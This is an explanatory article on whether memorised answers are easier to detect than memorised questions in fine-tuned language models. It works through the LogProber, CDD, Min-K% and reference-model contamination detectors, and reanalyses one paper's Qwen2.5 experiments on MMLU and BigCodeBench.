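# Are memorised answers easier to detect than memorised questions in fine-tuned language models?

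## What does it mean for a model to memorise a question, or its answer?

A language model has memorised a text when training on that text makes the model assign it unusually high probability, sometimes high enough to reproduce it word for word. When the text is a question followed by its answer, the model may memorise one better than the other. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) point out in *LogProber*, a paper on detecting leaked test questions, that a model can memorise an answer and still assign the question low probability. In an appendix, they conjecture that this can happen because the model predicts the answer from the whole question but has to predict the question's first words from almost nothing.

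The puzzle matters mainly because of benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions with known answers that developers use to measure models. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) describes a benchmark score as a claim about capability. Contamination, the presence of test questions, answers or both in a model's training data, makes the score partly a measure of what the model has memorised. For example, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from public code repositories, in part because models from three developers could reproduce the original human fix, or details of the problem text, for some tasks (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced both for one task when the prompt gave only the task's identifier.

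Outsiders can seldom settle such a suspicion by searching the training data. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (Fu, Uzuner and colleagues, 2024) found that none of the ten leading models on a public leaderboard had a disclosed training set. Disclosure has since got worse. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average developer's score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 within a year, and training data was among the subjects companies were least open about. Outsiders can find leaks when the data is published. In July 2026 the German consortium behind the open model Soofi S documented one that outside readers had discovered in its training data, according to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model*. The data contained reworded test questions from GPQA, a science benchmark, in English and in machine-translated German.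 For most models outsiders can't check this way, so the evidence has to come from the model's behaviour, above all from the probabilities it gives to text.

### The probability of a question and the probability of an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words encoded as whole numbers. Given some text, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The text before a token is the token's context. The probability of a passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given its context. This product quickly becomes tiny, so researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. A token with probability 1 has a log-probability of zero, and less likely tokens have log-probabilities further below zero. "Surprise" here means only this distance below zero.

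For a benchmark item the sum splits in two:

log p(question, answer) = log p(question) + log p(answer | question)

The vertical bar means "given". The equation is the chain rule of probability, which holds for any model, however it was trained. Braun's definition of the question is useful because it covers everything the model receives before it must answer, including instructions, worked examples and, in a multiple-choice test, the answer options.

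For example, the item "Which planet is largest? Jupiter" splits into a question and its answer, "Jupiter". The probabilities below are invented, the logarithms are natural, and each word counts as one token.

| Token | Context | Probability | Log-probability | Belongs to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which | (nothing) | 0.01 | −4.6 | question |
| planet | Which | 0.001 | −6.9 | question |
| is | Which planet | 0.2 | −1.6 | question |
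| largest | Which planet is | 0.05 | −3.0 | question |
| ? | Which planet is largest | 0.5 | −0.7 | question |
| Jupiter | Which planet is largest? | 0.9 | −0.1 | answer |

The question's term is −16.8 and the answer's is −0.1. Part of that gap is due to length, because the question has five tokens and the answer has one. Averages per token are a fairer comparison, and they are still far apart, at about −3.4 and −0.1. But this imaginary model could produce these numbers without ever having been trained on the item. The answer is easy to predict because the question almost determines it, whereas a text can begin in many ways other than "Which". So a high log p(answer | question) is not in itself a sign of memorisation. The effect of training on the item is the change in these numbers from before training to after it.

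### Three ways to train on one item

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts. It adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss, which for language models is the negative log-probability of the training tokens. The developer chooses which tokens count toward the loss with a loss mask, which assigns each token a one or a zero. Tokens assigned a zero don't count toward the loss but still serve as context for later tokens.

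*Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes two common variants of the training loss. Ordinary instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, minimises −log p(answer | question). The alternative also includes the question's tokens in the loss, leaving out only fixed template text. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) expresses this choice as two weights, one on the prompt's tokens and one on the response's, with ordinary instruction tuning as the pair (0, 1). These weights can also represent the remaining case, in which only the question counts.

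| Kind of training | Weights (question, answer) | Tokens that count in the example | What training raises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question-and-answer | (1, 1) | Which planet is largest? Jupiter | log p(question, answer) |
| Answer-only | (0, 1) | Jupiter | log p(answer given question) |
| Question-only | (1, 0) | Which planet is largest? | log p(question) |

Yax and colleagues used the data format of the Alpaca instruction-tuning project for all three kinds of training. It has an instruction field and a response field, and the loss is computed only on the response. For question-and-answer training, they put both the question and the answer in the response field. For answer-only training, they put the question in the instruction field and the answer in the response field. For question-only training, they put only the question in the response field. Including the answer after the question with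 zero weight in the loss would have made no difference, because the model predicts each token only from the tokens before it.

Each kind of training also occurs outside the laboratory. A web page that prints a puzzle with its solution amounts to question-and-answer training if it is in a pretraining corpus, the text on which a model first learns. A research paper that quotes the puzzle without solving it amounts to question-only training. Answer-only training is common when fine-tuning assistants, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual reason: the assistant should learn to respond to users, and a loss on their prompts wastes training signal and can lead the model to memorise the prompts.

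Under answer-only training, the loss contains no term for the question, so nothing directly raises the question's probability. This explains the opening puzzle, since we would expect the model to learn the answer well while still assigning the question a low probability. The conjecture about context concerns the less obvious case of question-and-answer training, where the loss also includes every question token. In a multiple-choice item, a single answer letter may follow dozens of question tokens. If the model still learns the letter better than the wording, the letter's share of the loss cannot be the reason.

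### Training, recall and detection

People often say that a model "has memorised" a benchmark when they mean that the benchmark was in the training data, that the model can reproduce it, or that an outsider can tell. In practice, these do not always occur together.

Whether a model was trained on an item is a fact about its training data. Fu and colleagues define it with a function that equals 1 if the training set contains anything that counts as the same item and 0 otherwise. They let the researcher decide what counts as the same, which is not trivial when questions are reworded, as in the Soofi S data. Recall is a fact about the model's behaviour, namely that it reproduces text it was trained on or gives that text high probability. Detection means using the model's behaviour to tell trained items from untrained ones, so it succeeds only if the model behaves differently on the two groups.

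Models commonly fail to recall text they were trained on. The studies that Fu and colleagues review found that a model needs repeated exposure to a text to reproduce it word for word, and that reproduction becomes more likely in larger models and with longer prompts. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) therefore applies a one-way rule: extracting a memorised text from a model shows that the text was in the training data, but a text's presence there does not mean that anyone can extract it.

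A model can also produce output that looks like recall of a text it wasn't trained on. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained models from scratch and collected 50-token passages whose second half a model could complete from the first. When they deleted those passages from the data and trained again, the new model still completed about 40% of them. Many of these had near-duplicates elsewhere in the data, and others followed a pattern, such as counting, that a model can continue. With a stricter filter that also removed partial matches, the model completed only about 1%, so most of the 40% was due to a narrow definition of "the same text".

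The most important case for this question is one where a model recalls an answer perfectly but nobody can detect it. Yax and colleagues give a suitable example, which asks for the next character in the sequence 17817817817817817. Suppose a developer trains one copy of a capable model on this question and its answer, 8, and leaves a second copy alone. The first copy recalls the answer perfectly, but the second also gives 8 with a probability close to 1 because the pattern is obvious. Someone who examines only the answers therefore can't tell the copies apart. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this more starkly in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*. They gave a model 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 from elsewhere and asked it to repeat them, and it reproduced both kinds at the same rate.

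The reverse also happens. Cooper and colleagues compared the probabilities that Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, gave to 50-token stretches of books in its training data with those it gave to newer books by the same authors. The newer books set the bar, and at its highest the bar stood at a probability of 10⁻²¹. A passage just above it would take some 3 × 10²¹ attempts to have a 95% chance of appearing once, so in any practical sense the model cannot produce it. It still counts as evidence of memorisation, because no comparable untrained passage scored as high. (Spread over 50 tokens, 10⁻²¹ is a fairly respectable 0.38 per token.)

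Showing that memorised answers are easier to recall does not show that they are easier to detect. A long, informative context helps a model recall an answer it was trained on, but it may also help a model that was not trained on it find the same answer.

### How to score a detector

A detector gives every item a score and flags the items whose score passes some threshold. Take a test with 100 contaminated and 100 clean items, the design that Yax and colleagues use, and four imaginary detectors:

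| Detector | Contaminated items flagged | Clean items flagged | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 100 | 100 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Flips a coin | 50 | 50 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Cautious | 20 | 0 | 20% | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Good | 80 | 10 | 80% | 10% | 89% | 85% |

The hit rate is the share of contaminated items that the detector flags. Papers usually call this "recall", but here "recall" refers to what the model does. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean items flagged. Precision is the share of flagged items that are contaminated, and accuracy is the share of all 200 items that the detector classifies correctly. The hit rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because a useless detector that flags every item would have a perfect hit rate.

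Precision depends on the mix of items as well as on the detector. If the good detector in the last row is applied to 10 contaminated items and 1,000 clean ones, it will flag about 8 contaminated items and 100 clean ones, and its precision will drop from 89% to about 7%.

Real results are often less clear-cut than those in the table. Cooper and colleagues gave OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, the first 50 tokens of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it continued them exactly. With 10-token continuations, it succeeded on 7.54% of the passages it was trained on, compared with a false-alarm rate of 1.84% on passages written after its training. With 50-token continuations, the rates fell to 0.74% and 0.04%. A longer match is stronger evidence of memorisation, but much rarer. A multiple-choice answer is only one letter, far shorter than even the 10-token continuations.

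All these measures depend on where the threshold is set. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a random trained item gets a higher score than a random untrained one. With 100 items of each kind, it is the share of the 10,000 possible pairs that the detector puts in the right order. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. Fu and colleagues found values close to 50% on pretraining data and as high as 99.4% on one fine-tuning dataset. However, AUROC gives weight to thresholds at which the false-alarm rate would be unacceptably high. Someone who wants to accuse a developer of training on the test cares about the hit rate at a very low false-alarm rate, and two detectors with the same AUROC can differ widely there.

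## How do detectors look for a memorised question or a memorised answer?

To check whether a model was trained on a test item, an outsider can measure how well the model predicts the question or examine the answers it gives. LogProber, the detector from Yax and colleagues, scores only the question. CDD (Contamination Detection via output Distribution) uses only the answers, measuring how similar they are when the model answers the same question many times. Some simpler scores, based on average log-probabilities, work on either the question or the answer.

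### An early check on the questions

Researchers looked for contamination in the question before either detector existed. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, and checked whether OpenAI's GPT-3 might have memorised it. They reasoned that a memorised question would have low entropy, meaning here a high average log-probability per token, and that the model would also tend to answer it correctly. If memorisation were common, accuracy should therefore be higher in subjects with more predictable questions.

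Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-3 did somewhat worse in the subjects whose questions it predicted better. The correlation between a subject's average question log-probability and GPT-3's accuracy was −0.43 when the prompt held only the question, and −0.56 when it also held worked examples. They took this as a sign that GPT-3 had not memorised the exact questions.

This is fairly weak evidence. Each data point is a whole subject with at least 100 test questions, so a few memorised questions would barely move it. Subjects also differ in how formulaic their questions are, which affects the log-probability whether or not the model has seen them. Most of the questions came from documents or websites that print the answers on a separate page. Training on the question page alone may not raise accuracy, so the check could miss that kind of contamination.

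### LogProber: scoring the question

LogProber ignores accuracy and scores each question separately. The third version of the paper gives the following procedure:

1. Run the model once over the question and record the log-probability of each token.
2. Sort the log-probabilities.
3. Add them up one at a time, keeping the running total after each token.
4. Average the running totals and drop the minus sign. This is the area between the curve of running totals and zero, if the whole question has width 1.
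5. Take the logarithm of the area. Yax and colleagues call the result the Safe Score, and LogProber flags the question if it is below 1.

For a question of n tokens with sorted log-probabilities ℓ₁, ℓ₂, …, ℓₙ, this amounts to:

area = −(1/n) × [ℓ₁ + (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂) + … + (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ)]

Safe Score = log(area)

With natural logarithms, a Safe Score of 1 corresponds to an area of about 2.72. Yax and colleagues chose 1 as the threshold because it worked well in almost all their experiments. They warn that a score is hard to interpret without comparing it to the scores of other texts.

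A fixed LogProber threshold is stricter for longer questions because the area adds up surprise over the whole question, and dividing by n only fixes the width of the curve. Suppose the model gives every token in a question the same probability. LogProber flags a ten-token question if that probability is above about 61%, but the cutoff rises to about 90% for 50 tokens and about 95% for 100.

The first version of the paper instead summarised the curve by fitting an exponential function with two parameters, A and B. An exponential curve that levels off needs two numbers, one for how far it falls and one for how quickly. The area replaces both with a single number.

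### The sorting order changes the verdict

The third version's text for step 2 puts the least surprising tokens first, but its pseudocode sorts the log-probabilities in ascending order, which puts the most negative, and therefore most surprising, tokens first.

The difference can be large. Take a ten-token question with invented log-probabilities of −4, −1 and eight times −0.1:

| Place in the sorted list | Least surprising first: value | Running total | Most surprising first: value | Running total |
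|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −4 | −4.0 |
| 2 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −1 | −5.0 |
| 3 | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.1 | −5.1 |
| 4 | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.1 | −5.2 |
| 5 | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | −5.3 |
| 6 | −0.1 | −0.6 | −0.1 | −5.4 |
| 7 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.1 | −5.5 |
| 8 | −0.1 | −0.8 | −0.1 | −5.6 |
| 9 | −1 | −1.8 | −0.1 | −5.7 |
| 10 | −4 | −5.8 | −0.1 | −5.8 |
| **Area** | | **1.12** | | **5.26** |
| **Safe Score** | | **0.11 (flagged)** | | **1.66 (not flagged)** |

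The first token in the list is included in all ten running totals, and the last in only one. The −4 therefore counts ten times as much when the most surprising tokens come first as when they come last.

This matters for the conjecture about context because the example fits the pattern it predicts, in which the model has memorised all of a question except its opening words. With the least surprising tokens first, LogProber gives the opening little weight and flags the question. With the most surprising first, the −4 alone pushes the area past 2.72. Any single token with a probability below about 6.6% is then enough to keep the question from being flagged, and the first word of a question will often be such a token.

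Sorting also discards the words' positions. A surprising last word raises the Safe Score as much as a surprising first word, so a high score alone can't show that the surprise was at the beginning.

The paper's evidence is mixed on which order the experiments used. Yax and colleagues describe a curve that flattens out once the model can predict the rest of the text. That fits the pseudocode or the original reading order, but not the order given in the text, because putting the least surprising tokens first makes the curve steeper towards the end. Their results, however, fit the text better. They trained a model on 100 multiple-choice questions with their answers, and LogProber flagged nearly all of these questions in the two runs with higher learning rates.

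That would be hard to achieve if the most surprising tokens came first. A model's probabilities for 100 different questions can't add up to more than 1 (assuming none is the beginning of another), so at most 15 of them can have a probability above 6.6%. When a model has memorised a question well, nearly all the remaining surprise is in the few tokens that distinguish it from other questions. If the most surprising tokens come first, the area is then close to the question's total surprise, so only about 15 of the 100 could fall below the threshold. The experiments therefore probably kept the tokens in text order, unless the code skipped each question's first token, which would remove much of the surprise.

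### CDD: comparing the model's answers with each other

*Generalization or Memorization* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced CDD, which relies on the idea that training on an item makes the model's answers to it unusually alike. A model normally draws each token at random, according to the probabilities it assigns. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At 0 the model always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding), and at higher temperatures its choices vary more.

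CDD works as follows:

1. Give the model the question and generate one greedy answer.
2. Generate 50 more answers at a temperature of 0.8.
3. Compute the edit distance between each sampled answer and the greedy answer. This is the smallest number of single-token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other.
4. Find the share of sampled answers whose edit distance is at most α × l, where l is the length of the longest sample, capped at 100 tokens. Dong and colleagues call this share the peakedness.
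5. Flag the item if the peakedness exceeds ξ.

As a formula:

peakedness = (number of samples with edit distance ≤ α × l) / 50

The default settings are α = 0.05 and ξ = 0.01. For answers of 100 tokens or more, a sample therefore counts as close if it is within five edits of the greedy answer.

Dong and colleagues first define the distances relative to the correct answer, but then replace it throughout with the greedy answer, because a developer may have trained the model on a variant of the item with a different solution. The greedy answer is their best guess at what the model memorised.

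Their paper prints real answers that can serve as a worked case. They trained CodeLlama-7B, a code model from Meta, on a programming problem that asks for the sum of those among the first k numbers in a list that have at most two digits. The model saw the problem twice. Most of its answers were then one-line programs like this:

`return sum(x for x in arr[:k] if len(str(x)) <= 2)`

Suppose this is the greedy answer, the nine others that they print are the samples, and each name, number and symbol is one token. The longest sample has about 30 tokens, so α × l is 1.5 and a sample can differ from the greedy answer by at most one edit. Only one sample, an exact copy, qualifies. Another has an extra pair of square brackets, which takes two edits, and another calls the variable `a` instead of `x`, which takes three. A programmer would regard all of these as the same answer. The peakedness is 1/9,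 or about 0.11, which is far above the threshold of 0.01, so CDD flags the item.

By contrast, the answers that Dong and colleagues print from the model without this training are longer, and none is close to a copy of another. They take quite different approaches. For example, one begins by sorting the list, and another loops over a range of digit counts.

### One matching answer is enough

With the default ξ of 0.01 and 50 samples, CDD flags an item if even one sample is close to the greedy answer, because a single close sample gives a peakedness of 0.02.

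Dong and colleagues argue that a repeated answer suggests memorisation, because a model that gives each token a probability of 0.95 has only about a 0.6% chance of producing the same 100 tokens again. But CDD draws 50 samples, and the chance that at least one of them matches is about 26%, or higher if near matches count. A fairly confident model could therefore trigger the detector quite often without having memorised anything.

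Both thresholds were set by intuition, and the test of ChatGPT for contamination with HumanEval, a set of programming problems, used stricter ones. With α = 0 and ξ = 0.2, at least 11 of the 50 samples have to match the greedy answer exactly. CDD still flagged 24% of the problems for an earlier version of ChatGPT and 41% for a later one. It flagged none of 90 problems from the competition site CodeForces that were newer than ChatGPT's training data. The difference suggests contamination, but the two sets also differed greatly in difficulty, since ChatGPT solved over 60% of the HumanEval problems and under 8% of the CodeForces ones.

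The argument about repeated answers also depends on the length of the answer. A model that gives each token a probability of 0.95 will rarely repeat a 100-token program, but it will repeat a one-letter answer 95% of the time. For any answer shorter than 20 tokens, α × l is less than 1, so only exact copies count, and exact copies of a short answer are common.

Multiple-choice questions are the extreme case. If the model always answers with one of four letters, the greedy answer is the most probable letter, so its probability is at least 25%, even if the model is guessing. The chance that none of 50 samples matches it is then at most 0.75⁵⁰, or less than one in a million. With the default settings, CDD therefore flags practically every item, whether or not the model trained on it. This happened when Yax and colleagues applied CDD to MMLU with one-character answers. Dong and colleagues had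 tested it only on programming and mathematical word problems, where answers are longer.

### Likelihood scores for either part

The simplest score is the average log-probability of a text's tokens. Papers refer to it as the loss or as perplexity, which is the same quantity on a different scale. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PDR*, a paper on detecting pretraining data, write it with the sign reversed from the usual loss, so that a higher score is stronger evidence of training. For a text of T tokens:

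loss score = (1/T) × Σ log p(token | context)

The sum runs over the question's tokens or the answer's, depending on which part the tester wants to score.

An average can hide a few very surprising tokens among many easy ones. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed a score called Min-K% Prob that uses only the most surprising tokens. They reasoned that an unfamiliar text is likely to contain a few words that the model finds very improbable, whereas a text from the training data is less likely to. If S is the set containing the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities:

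Min-K% = (1/size of S) × Σ log p(token | context), summed over the tokens in S

Min-K% uses a K of 20, chosen on a validation set from values between 10 and 50. The ten-token question from the LogProber example has a loss score of −0.58, but its Min-20% score is −2.5, the average log-probability of its two least likely tokens (−4 and −1). Min-K% would therefore make a memorised question look less memorised if its opening was surprising, as LogProber would with the most surprising tokens first.

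A later variant, Min-K%++, also considers what else the model could have predicted at each position. *Gap-K%* (2026) gives the formula:

z = (log p(token | context) − μ) / σ

μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the next token's log-probability when the model draws that token from its own distribution. A token gets a high z if it is much more probable than the model's typical choice at that point. The score is the average of the lowest z values.

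These formulas behave differently on a multiple-choice answer, which has only one token. The loss score and Min-K% become identical, since both are the log-probability of the letter. For a question with two possible answers, if the model gives the correct one a probability p above one half, the Min-K%++ score is z = √((1 − p)/p). This is 0.82 at p = 0.6 but 0.33 at p = 0.9, so the score falls as the model becomes more certain of the right answer. A detector that treats high scores as signs of training would rank the best-memorised answers last.

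Papers also compute the same score on different parts of an item. Dong and colleagues computed perplexity and Min-K% on the correct answer, given the question, and found that CDD did better. Sela (2026), in *No Memorization, No Detection*, computed them on the prompt, which is the question side, and found that CDD did worse, but the models were also much smaller. These results don't necessarily conflict, because perplexity was an answer-based detector in the first paper and a question-based detector in the second.

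### Comparison with a reference model

Like the answer "Jupiter" in the earlier example, a text can get a high loss score just because it is predictable. Comparing the model with a reference model, which ideally has not trained on the item, helps to isolate the effect of training:

reference score = loss score under the suspect model − loss score under the reference model

For example, if fine-tuning raises the average log-probability of the ten-token question from −2.4 to −0.58, the reference score is 1.82. If a proverb has an average log-probability of −0.5 under both models, its reference score is zero.

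*Learning on LLM Output Signatures for Gray-Box Behavior Analysis* (2025) notes that the method needs a reference model with a similar architecture, trained on separate data from a similar distribution, and that such a model is often impractical to obtain. For pretraining data, Shi and colleagues argue that training one would be too expensive even if the developer disclosed what kind of data it had used. They instead compared large models with smaller ones from the same family, such as LLaMA-65B with LLaMA-7B. However, a smaller model pretrained on the same data may have memorised some of the same texts, which reduces the difference between the two. In their tests on Wikipedia passages, the comparison averaged an AUROC of 66%, no better than the 67% for the plain loss score, while Min-K% reached 72%.

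Fine-tuning is a more favourable case if the developer started from a published model, because that model is an almost ideal reference for items that entered during fine-tuning. It has the same architecture and pretraining, so the difference in scores comes only from what the developer did afterwards. Comparing the two models can't reveal an item that was already in the pretraining data, because both have trained on it.

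### What access each detector needs

Researchers use inconsistent terms for access to a model. Liu, Yang and colleagues call access "grey-box" when an outsider can obtain a model's token probabilities but not its internal weights. Shi and colleagues and Yax and colleagues call the same access "black-box". Dong and colleagues use "black box" for models that may return only text. Of the detectors here, only CDD works on such models.

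| Detector | Part of the item | What it needs from the model | What else it needs | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogProber | Question | Log-probability of each question token | Nothing | One pass over the question |
| Loss score, Min-K% | Either | Log-probability of each scored token | The correct answer, to score the answer | One pass over the text |
| Min-K%++ | Either | Probabilities of all possible next tokens | The correct answer, to score the answer | One pass over the text |
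| Reference score | Either | Log-probability of each scored token | A reference model, and the correct answer to score the answer | One pass with each model |
| CDD | Answer | Generated text and control of the temperature | Nothing | 51 generated answers |

Yax and colleagues suggest that LogProber could work without log-probabilities if the tester estimated them by sampling. The tester would give the model the beginning of the question, generate the next token many times, and count how often the real one came up. They acknowledge that this would take more computation. The tester would have to repeat the process for every token in the question, and the most surprising tokens would need the most samples. A token with a probability of 0.001 turns up on average once in 1,000 samples, so estimating its probability with any precision would take many thousands.

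## What did the experiment behind the claim find?

Yax and colleagues ran LogProber and CDD on the same fine-tuned models, with the same leaked test items. LogProber detected nearly every leaked question after strong training but missed most of them after much weaker training, while CDD still flagged nearly all the leaked programming problems. This surprised Yax and colleagues, who proposed the explanation about context to account for it.

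### How the experiment worked

The experiment used Qwen2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and two benchmarks. MMLU supplied multiple-choice questions, and BigCodeBench, a set of programming problems, supplied tasks in which the model has to write out a longer answer. For each benchmark, Yax and colleagues did the following:

1. They collected 10,000 ordinary training items. For MMLU these came from the benchmark's own training questions, and for code from MBXP, another collection of programming problems.
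2. They chose 100 test items and added 100 copies of each, which brought the total to 20,000.
3. They fine-tuned the model for five epochs, or passes over the data, with question-and-answer training.
4. They applied both detectors to the 100 leaked items and to 100 other test items that they had kept out of the training data.

They also trained a control model on the 10,000 ordinary items alone.

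The contamination was very heavy by count. Leaked items made up half of the training data, and training repeated each one 500 times. Sela regards a single copy as the most realistic case.

The runs differed in their learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model's parameters. Yax and colleagues used 5 × 10⁻⁴, 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 5 × 10⁻⁶. The lowest of these is very low for their training method, QLoRA, which compresses the original model and trains only a small set of added parameters, called an adapter. *QLoRA* (Dettmers and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the method, used 2 × 10⁻⁴ for models with 7 or 13 billion parameters and 1 × 10⁻⁴ for models with 33 or 65 billion. These rates are 40 and 20 times as high as the lowest rate Yax and colleagues used.

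The more recent *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) found an even higher best rate. It tested a range of learning rates for LoRA, the same method without the compression, on Qwen3 and Llama models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. A rate of about 10⁻³ worked best at every size, and the lowest rate tested was 3 × 10⁻⁵, six times the lowest one here. Rates were judged by how well the models predicted new data rather than by memorisation, so this is only a rough comparison. Still, 5 × 10⁻⁶ is clearly gentle training, even if the model sees each item 500 times.

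The paper is inconsistent about the model's size. The appendix's title and figure captions name the 7-billion-parameter version, but the first sentence names the 32-billion-parameter version, and the appendix gives the model's size as the reason for using QLoRA. This matters because larger models tend to memorise more.

CDD ran with its default thresholds and 50 samples, but at a temperature of 1 instead of the 0.8 that Dong and colleagues used. If anything, the higher temperature should have made false alarms rarer.

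### The results

The table gives all twelve results. The F1 score in the last column is the harmonic mean of precision and hit rate.

| Benchmark | Learning rate | Detector | Accuracy | Precision | Hit rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | LogProber | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| MMLU | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | CDD | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0.67 |
| MMLU | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | LogProber | 98% | 100% | 95% | 0.97 |
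| MMLU | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | CDD | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0.67 |
| MMLU | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | LogProber | 57% | 100% | 13% | 0.23 |
| MMLU | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | CDD | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0.67 |
| BigCodeBench | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | LogProber | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| BigCodeBench | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | CDD | 63% | 58% | 95% | 0.72 |
| BigCodeBench | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | LogProber | 99% | 100% | 99% | 0.99 |
| BigCodeBench | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | CDD | 68% | 62% | 93% | 0.74 |
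| BigCodeBench | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | LogProber | 50% | 100% | 1% | 0.02 |
| BigCodeBench | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | CDD | 76% | 68% | 97% | 0.80 |

At the two higher learning rates, LogProber is close to perfect on both benchmarks. At the lowest learning rate, its hit rate drops to 13% on MMLU and 1% on BigCodeBench. CDD's hit rate on BigCodeBench is 97% at that learning rate, and its accuracy is the highest of its three runs.

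Yax and colleagues say LogProber failed because such a low learning rate hardly changes how the model predicts the question. They find CDD's unexpected success harder to explain, but "believe it could come from" the difference in context. At the start of a question, the model has too little context to predict the first few tokens accurately, which raises LogProber's Safe Score. At the start of the answer, it has the whole question as context, which may be enough for it to retrieve a memorised text. They did not test this explanation.

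### What a lack of context would have to explain

LogProber flagged at least 95 of the 100 leaked questions in each run at the two higher learning rates, even though the first words of a question have almost no context at any rate. Lack of context could therefore explain the failure only in combination with the weak training, for instance if weak training leaves a trace that shows up only after a long context.

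Context may explain the difference, but most tokens in a question also have a long context. The 80th token of a 100-token programming problem, for example, follows 79 others. If context is the explanation, the model should recall the end of the question about as well as the beginning of the answer, and only the question's opening should remain hard to predict.

The results at the higher learning rates suggest that the most surprising tokens come last in LogProber's sorted list. In that order, LogProber easily flags a 100-token question that the model has memorised except for its first five tokens. Even if each of those five has a log-probability of −5, the Safe Score is only −0.3. A surprising opening can distort LogProber's result if the most surprising tokens come first in the list.

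If the experiments used that order, a few surprising opening words could hardly explain why 99 of the 100 leaked problems went undetected. Much of the rest of each problem must also have been surprising, which suggests that the model had not learned the questions very thoroughly.

### Why CDD did better with weaker training

It is odd that CDD's accuracy on code improves as the training gets weaker. The number of items behind each percentage explains it. The counts below are a reconstruction and do not appear in the paper. They assume that each result covers 100 leaked and 100 clean problems:

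leaked problems flagged = hit rate × 100

clean problems flagged = leaked problems flagged × (1/precision − 1)

At the highest learning rate, for example, CDD flagged 95 leaked problems with a precision of 0.58, so it also flagged about 95 × (1/0.58 − 1) ≈ 69 clean ones. It therefore classified 95 leaked and 31 clean problems correctly, or 126 out of 200, which matches the published accuracy of 63%.

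| Learning rate | Leaked problems flagged | Clean problems flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 95 | about 69 | 63% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 93 | about 57 | 68% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 97 | about 46 | 76% |

The paper rounds its figures, so the counts of clean problems could be off by one or so, but the pattern is still clear. CDD recognised almost the same number of leaked problems each time, and the small differences between 93, 95 and 97 could easily be chance. Its accuracy rose because it raised fewer false alarms.

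A likely reason is that strong fine-tuning makes a model's answers more uniform. Half of the training data was copies of 100 problems and their solutions, so a strongly trained model may answer all similar problems in much the same way, even ones it has never seen. A weakly trained model keeps more of the original variety in its answers. If so, the improvement at the lowest learning rate comes from how the model answers unfamiliar problems, and isn't evidence that it recalls familiar ones better.

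CDD did detect an effect of the leak, however. It flagged 46 of the clean problems, so suppose it would have flagged 46 of the leaked ones without the leak. Training on them then accounts for the other 51 it flagged, out of a possible 54. Even at 5 × 10⁻⁶, the model's answers to leaked problems clearly differed from its answers to clean ones. The accuracy of 76% is also close to the 71.5% that Dong and colleagues measured for CDD on code in the original paper.

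### A flagged answer need not be known by heart

Yax and colleagues' explanation assumes that the model has memorised the answers. CDD's 97% hit rate seems to support this, but much weaker recall could produce the same rate, because one close match among 50 samples is enough for a flag.

Suppose each sampled answer to a leaked problem has a 7% chance of closely matching the greedy answer. The chance that at least one of 50 samples matches is then 1 − 0.93⁵⁰, or about 97%. For clean problems, a 1.2% chance per sample is enough to produce a false-alarm rate of about 46%. These two per-sample rates would therefore be enough to produce CDD's results on code. The difference between them would be a real effect of training, but few people would say a model had memorised an answer that it closely matched in only 7% of samples.

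Because CDD compares the samples with the model's own greedy answer, it also flags a model that keeps repeating the same wrong program. A direct test of recall would count how often the model reproduces the solution it was trained on.

### The multiple-choice results can't test the claim

On MMLU, CDD has a hit rate of 100%, a precision of 50% and an accuracy of 50% at all three learning rates, which is what a detector would score if it flagged everything.

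The cause is the length of the answers. Yax and colleagues ended each prompt with an opening bracket so that the model would give its letter immediately instead of reasoning first. The fine-tuned models sometimes invented further text after the answer, and asking them in the prompt to stop was not very effective, so Yax and colleagues cut each answer to a single character.

With answers this short, even a model that is guessing triggers CDD's default threshold. CDD therefore can't tell leaked questions from clean ones, however well the model has memorised the leaked ones.

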